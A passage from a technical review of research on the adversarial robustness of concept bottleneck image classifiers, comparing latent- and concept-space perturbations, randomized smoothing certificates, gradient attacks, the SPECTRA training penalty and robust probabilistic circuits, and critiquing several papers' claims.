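*Interpretable but Fragile?* argues that earlier studies disagree because they perturb different things. It compares two kinds of perturbation using a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers, the latent code, into a picture. Partway through, an added encoder converts the generator's features into concepts, and a decoder converts these back so that the generator can finish the picture. The generator for CUB birds has 15 concepts, and the one for RIVAL-10, a set of photographs in the ten CIFAR-10 classes, has 18.

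A *latent-space* perturbation adds a small amount to the latent code, which changes the image smoothly. A *concept-space* perturbation switches some concepts between present and absent before the generator finishes the image. In both cases the classifiers receive only the finished image. The switched concepts belong to the generator, not to the CBM's bottleneck.

The researchers compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a post-hoc CBM on the same backbone. They kept only pictures that both networks assigned to the same class, and treated that class as correct. Both networks therefore start at 100%, and the tests measure how consistent their predictions are, not how accurate they are or how much the bottleneck reduces accuracy.

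Keeping the class prediction unchanged is also a questionable goal for concept-space perturbations. If the generator changes a bird's wing colour and beak, the image may now show another species, and the classifier may be right to change its prediction.

With random perturbations, the CBM was slightly less consistent than the ordinary network on birds. A small amount of latent noise changed 27.1% of the ordinary network's predictions and 31.4% of the CBM's. Switching one random concept changed 42.7% and 45.0%, respectively, and switching five changed 77.7% and 80.1%. After correction for testing nine settings, only the difference for five switched concepts remained statistically significant. On RIVAL-10, the perturbations changed at most 1% of either network's predictions, except when the generator switched ten concepts, which changed about 6% for both.

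### Certificates from randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into one with a certified radius. The software classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the class with the most votes. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the winning class A has a probability $p_A$ of getting a vote, and the runner-up B has a probability $p_B$. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the radius is

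$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

An attacker who moves the input by a length $r$ moves all its noisy copies by the same amount. In the worst case, A's probability falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-r/\sigma)$ and B's rises to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+r/\sigma)$. The two probabilities are equal when $r=R$. With $\sigma=0.1$, $p_A=0.84$ and $p_B=0.16$, the radius $R$ is about 0.1. The software estimates $p_A$ and $p_B$ from a sample of noisy copies, here 1,000.

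*Interpretable but Fragile?* adds the noise to the latent code, so the certified radius $R$ covers changes to that code and guarantees nothing about changes to pixels. On birds, with $\sigma=0.1$, the smoothed ordinary network agreed with the reference class on 81.7% of pictures and had an average radius of 0.103, compared with 77.2% and 0.092 for the CBM. On RIVAL-10, both networks had a radius of about $2.46\sigma$ at every noise level. This is close to the maximum that 1,000 unanimous votes can certify, so the test could not have shown a difference between them.

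For concept-space perturbations, the software switches each concept with probability $\rho$ and takes a vote in the same way. The certificate is now the number of concepts that an attacker can switch without changing the winner. With $\rho=0.1$, a given concept keeps its original state in 90% of the votes. If an attacker switches it, the original state appears in only 10%. A class with a share $p$ of the votes, where $p$ is above 0.9, therefore keeps at least

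$$0.1+9\,(p-0.9)$$

of them in the worst case. If all the other votes go to one rival, this share exceeds one half only when $p$ is above 94.4%. Few bird pictures can meet this standard, since switching a single concept already changes over 40% of predictions. The average certificate was 0.002 concepts for the ordinary network and 0.001 for the CBM, so neither had any useful guarantee.

Prototypes also did not make the class prediction more robust in similar tests on PixPNet, which ties its prototypes to image regions more precisely than ProtoPNet does. With Gaussian latent noise at $\sigma=0.1$, 44.0% of PixPNet's predictions changed, compared with 39.2% for the ordinary network. PixPNet's average certified radius was 0.068.

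### Optimized attacks on the generator

The researchers also used APGD, the gradient attack in AutoAttack, to find the worst perturbation of the latent code or of the generator's concepts. The table shows how many bird pictures kept their class.

| Attacked space | Budget | Ordinary | CBM | Ordinary, smoothed | CBM, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent | 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% | 33.5% | 47.0% |
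| Latent | 0.03 | 8.0% | 23.5% | 16.5% | 33.5% |
| Concept | 0.01 | 72.0% | 60.5% | 80.5% | 71.0% |
| Concept | 0.03 | 44.0% | 41.0% | 58.5% | 55.5% |

The concept bottleneck model was more resistant to latent-space attacks but less resistant to concept-space attacks. The researchers conclude that the bottleneck filters out some smooth changes but makes the network more sensitive to changes in meaning.

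The latent-space result needs a stronger test because it is the opposite of the result for random noise, which changed the CBM's predictions more often than the other network's. A network can handle random noise badly and the worst perturbation well, but the CBM may instead be giving APGD poor gradients, as one of the defenses in Croce and Hein's tests did. Testing each network on the pictures that fooled the other would check this with little compute, and the pictures should transfer well because the two networks share a backbone.

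The concept-space gap is 11.5 points at the smaller budget but 3 points at the larger one. With a sample of about 200 pictures, as in the study's other tests, a 3-point gap is within sampling error.

The attack budgets and the certificates must also measure length differently. With $\sigma=0.01$, smoothing certified an average radius of over 0.02 for the ordinary network, and more noise gave larger radii. Yet APGD with a budget of 0.01 fooled the smoothed network on two thirds of the pictures. The attack budget probably applies to each number in the latent code separately, so the whole perturbation can be much longer.

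### Whether similar classes favour the bottleneck

The researchers suggest that concept bottlenecks help most when classes resemble one another. They added ten classes to RIVAL-10 that resemble the original ones. In one test with latent noise, the ordinary ResNet-50 changed 8.0% of its predictions, while the concept bottleneck model changed 6.1%.

But the result depends on the backbone. On the same 20 classes with DenseNet-161, latent noise of 0.3 changed 6.7% of the ordinary network's predictions and 10.0% of the CBM's. The CBM was less consistent under random perturbations on bird species, which are also very similar classes. The number of concepts had no steady effect. With 27 concepts the CBM was slightly more consistent under the largest concept change, and with 36 it was slightly less.

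### Which spaces an attacker can reach

An attacker usually controls the image and nothing else, which is the situation that attacks within a pixel budget describe.

Someone who can submit generated pictures can attack in latent space by searching for a latent code whose picture fools the classifier. Attacking a particular photograph this way is harder, because the attacker must first find a latent code for it, and the generator may not be able to reproduce it accurately. Concept-space attacks on a generator resemble photo editing. The attacker can recolor a bird's wing, for example, but anyone who knows the bird may notice.

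The CBM's own concept scores are computed inside the classifier, so an attacker can change them through the pixels but can set them directly only with access to the running software. Someone with that access could usually overwrite the predicted class too. Direct changes matter more when the software lets users correct concepts, because a malicious or mistaken correction then changes the class by design.

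Access during training opens other routes. Baniecki and Biecek suggest that an attacker could target systems that generate and label concepts automatically.

### Distances inside the concept layer

*When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, 2026) studies how far the concept scores of a concept bottleneck model (CBM) must move to change the predicted class. The threat model is an attacker who perturbs pixels, but for the main measurements Sridhar changes the concept scores directly. The CBM has a ResNet-18 backbone, 312 concepts and a linear class predictor, and it classifies images of 15 bird species from the CUB dataset.

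For a concept vector $c$, a predicted class $y$ and a target class $t$, the shortest change that makes the scores of $y$ and $t$ equal has length

$$\frac{(w_y-w_t)\cdot c+b_y-b_t}{\|w_y-w_t\|}$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the weights and constants of the class predictor. The smallest of these lengths over all the target classes is the distance $\rho$ to the nearest boundary.

The defense, SPECTRA, uses no adversarial training. It adds the term $-\lambda_s\log(1+\rho^2)$ to the training loss, which rewards large distances. These are some of the results:

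| Weight $\lambda_s$ | Clean accuracy | Reported distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.004 | 77.3% | 0.58 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.3 |
| 0.1 | 61.6% | 4,250 |
| 1 | 46.0% | 37 million |

The abstract claims that the distance rises from 0.46 to over 4,200 with an accuracy loss of at most 2.2%, but the distance and the accuracy loss come from different models. The model that loses 2 points of accuracy has a distance of 14.3, and the one with a distance of 4,250 loses 10.6 points.

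The larger distances also cannot be distances between concept vectors, because each of the 312 scores lies between 0 and 1, so two vectors can be at most $\sqrt{312}\approx17.7$ apart. If changing an image's class required a larger change than this, every possible concept vector would get the same class, and the network could not recognize 15 species with 61.6% accuracy. The reported figures must result from some other scaling or an error.

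Training with this loss can make the distance very large without providing useful robustness. If the weights of two classes become nearly equal while their constants stay different, the denominator in the formula approaches zero and the distance grows without limit. The class prediction then barely depends on the concepts. The falling accuracy at large $\lambda_s$ is consistent with this.

Sridhar argues that greater distances in concept space must also make pixel attacks harder. If the concept predictor has Lipschitz constant $L$, changing the concepts by a length $d$ requires a pixel change of at least $d/L$. But a longer concept change does not always need a longer pixel change, although the paper claims it does. Suppose the concept predictor copies one pixel and multiplies another by 10. Changing the first concept by 1 needs a pixel change of 1, while changing the second by 2 needs only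 0.2. Without a measured $L$ for each model, we can't draw definite conclusions about pixel attacks from the table. The direct evidence consists of two example photographs, on which only the defended model kept its class.

The experiment also has no ordinary network for comparison, so it can't show whether the bottleneck made the class prediction easier to attack. It shows only that the class predictor's decision boundaries were close to the concept scores.

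### Classes from combinations of attributes

Chen and Zhao ask whether the class can survive even when an attack succeeds in changing some concepts. For each attribute $k$ in their neural probabilistic circuit, such as the colour of a traffic sign, a recognition network gives a probability for every value $a_k$. The model then considers every combination $a=(a_1,\dots,a_K)$ and computes

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_a P(y\mid a)\prod_{k=1}^{K}P(a_k\mid x)$$

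The product is the probability that the image shows combination $a$, and the circuit gives $P(y\mid a)$, the probability of class $y$ for that combination.

Suppose an image shows the digits 6, 3 and 7, and the task is to report their sum, 16. An attack lowers the predicted probability of the 6 to 0.1 and raises that of a 9 to 0.9. The model now gives most weight to the combination 9-3-7. If this combination never occurred in training, the circuit has little basis for assigning it a class, and the prediction can be wrong.

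The robust version, RNPC, works like an error-correcting code. It lists the typical combinations $V_c$ of each class $c$ and forms a neighbourhood $N(c,r)$ by adding the untypical combinations that differ from one of them in at most $r$ attributes. If typical combinations of different classes always differ in at least $d$ attributes, $r$ is $(d-1)/2$, rounded down, so no combination can belong to two neighbourhoods. The score of class $y$ is then

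$$\sum_c P\big(a\in N(c,r)\mid x\big)\sum_{a\in V_c}P(y\mid a)$$

and the model rescales the scores to sum to 1. In the digit dataset, typical combinations differ in all three digits, so $r=1$. The combination 9-3-7 is one digit away from 6-3-7 and at least two from every other typical combination. All of its probability therefore counts towards 6-3-7, and the answer stays 16.

### What the theorems guarantee

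Chen and Zhao prove that a perturbation changes the original circuit's class probabilities by no more than the sum of the changes it makes to the attribute probabilities. They measure each change by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The circuit therefore cannot amplify the total change in the attribute probabilities, whereas a linear class predictor with large weights can. The bound holds for any fixed table of class probabilities, because averaging over such a table never increases total variation. It does not make the attribute predictions more stable.

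A further theorem compares the original with RNPC. It assumes that the attributes are independent given the image, and that the recognition network is randomized so that no permitted perturbation multiplies or divides an attribute probability by more than $e^{\epsilon}$. Here $\epsilon$ is a privacy parameter, not the attack budget. With $\alpha=e^{K\epsilon}-1$ and $N$ possible attribute combinations, the theorem bounds the change by $N\alpha/2$ for the original and by $\alpha$ for RNPC. Three digits give 1,000 combinations, so the bound for the original is 500 times larger.

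However, the gap comes from a loose step in the proof. If a combination has probability $p$, that probability changes by at most $\alpha p$. Since the probabilities of all the combinations sum to 1, half the sum of the changes is at most $\alpha/2$, however many combinations there are. The original model thus has an even lower bound than the one given for RNPC. The theorem does not show that RNPC is more robust, so the evidence for that has to come from the experiments.

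### Accuracy on well-separated data

Chen and Zhao tested on images containing three or five digits, synthetic faces with eight attributes, and a subset of German traffic signs with four attributes. They chose the attribute combinations or grouped the classes so that typical combinations for different classes differ in at least three attributes. The recognition networks are small and fully connected, not convolutional.

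RNPC's clean accuracy was between 99.4% and 99.95% on the four datasets, about the same as the original circuit's and slightly higher than an ordinary CBM's. Each PGD attack targeted one attribute. On five-digit images with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.11 (28/255), accuracy on the attacked digit fell to nearly zero. RNPC still predicted over 80% of the sums correctly, while the original circuit and the ordinary CBM predicted fewer than 40% correctly. On faces, the two circuits performed about equally well, and both did better than the CBM.

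On traffic signs, the circuits had an advantage only at small budgets. Attacks there on one attribute also changed the others, and a radius of 1 can correct only one wrong attribute. Adversarially training the recognition network made both circuits more robust than the undefended CBMs at every budget.

The attacks in these tests target individual attributes rather than RNPC's final class prediction. An attacker who wanted to change the class would push several attributes at once towards a combination typical of another class. Attacks on up to five digits narrowed RNPC's lead, but they were designed only to make each digit prediction wrong. An attack on the final class score would be a stricter test.

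Robustness needs to be read alongside accuracy, because an attack on the image can't change a prediction that ignores the image. In an experiment with radius $r=5$ on five-digit images, every neighbourhood contained every combination, so the prediction no longer depended on the image. Accuracy was 29.9% both with and without the attack.

In real datasets, it may not be possible to correct any attribute errors. Some classes in the full traffic-sign dataset differ in a single attribute, so the radius is zero. Repeating an attribute in the list increases the nominal distance between classes, as Chen and Zhao suggest, but an attack that changes the attribute would also change all its copies. New attributes that describe other parts of the image would help more, though people would have to label them.

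### Recombining concepts or retraining the network

RNPC adds no training time because it uses the same trained parts as the original circuit. It also predicts faster. On five-digit images, the original sums over 100,000 combinations, while RNPC evaluates the circuit for only 10 typical ones. Test time fell from 16.5 to 8.6 seconds. With the 112 yes-or-no concepts of CUB, the original would have to sum over $2^{112}$ combinations, which is impossible to do directly.

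Adversarially training a convolutional backbone takes much more computation, and Robust Concept Learning also made class predictions on CUB less accurate. But adversarial training makes the concept predictions more stable, while RNPC leaves them as fragile as before. In the digit example, RNPC would correctly predict 16 after the attack, but the digits it predicts would be 9, 3 and 7, which sum to 19.

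Such a mismatch can be a useful warning to the reader. The software could point out that the reported combination is untypical and show the typical one it resembles. A linear class predictor gives no such signal, but its explanation is simpler because each concept adds a fixed amount to the class score. With RNPC, the reader has to understand that the prediction depends on how close the reported combination is to a known one. The traffic-sign results suggest that adversarial training and RNPC can work together. Adversarial training reduces the number of wrong attributes, and RNPC corrects a few of those that remain.

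### Why the conclusions conflict

Only two of these studies compare a CBM with an ordinary network. Sridhar instead compares CBMs trained with different penalties, and Chen and Zhao compare several concept models with one another. Their results show that the class predictor affects robustness, but they don't show whether a network is more robust without a bottleneck.

The two papers that make the comparison use different kinds of CBM. Rasheed and colleagues got the best results with sequential training, perhaps because a backbone trained on concept labels alone learns more robust features than one trained on classes. The post-hoc CBM in *Interpretable but Fragile?* uses a frozen backbone, so it keeps any fragile features of the ordinary network. Both results could be right if the benefit comes from training on concepts and not from the bottleneck layer. The comparison between the circuits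 and the ordinary CBM has a similar problem, because the circuits' recognition networks learned from attributes alone, while the CBM learned concepts and classes together.

The attacks also differ. Rasheed and colleagues tried to change the class, and their CBMs did better under attacks that *Interpretable but Fragile?* describes as weak to moderate. Korshunova and colleagues' results show how such an advantage can disappear under stronger attacks. Changing a generator's concepts is a different test, since a network that responds to those changes may be working correctly.

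The result can also depend on the dataset. When classes are far apart, as in the original RIVAL-10, both kinds of network keep their predictions and the bottleneck appears harmless. When typical attribute combinations are far apart, as in the digit datasets, a class predictor can correct wrong concepts. Bird species are less separated in both respects, so an attacker may have to change only a few concepts.
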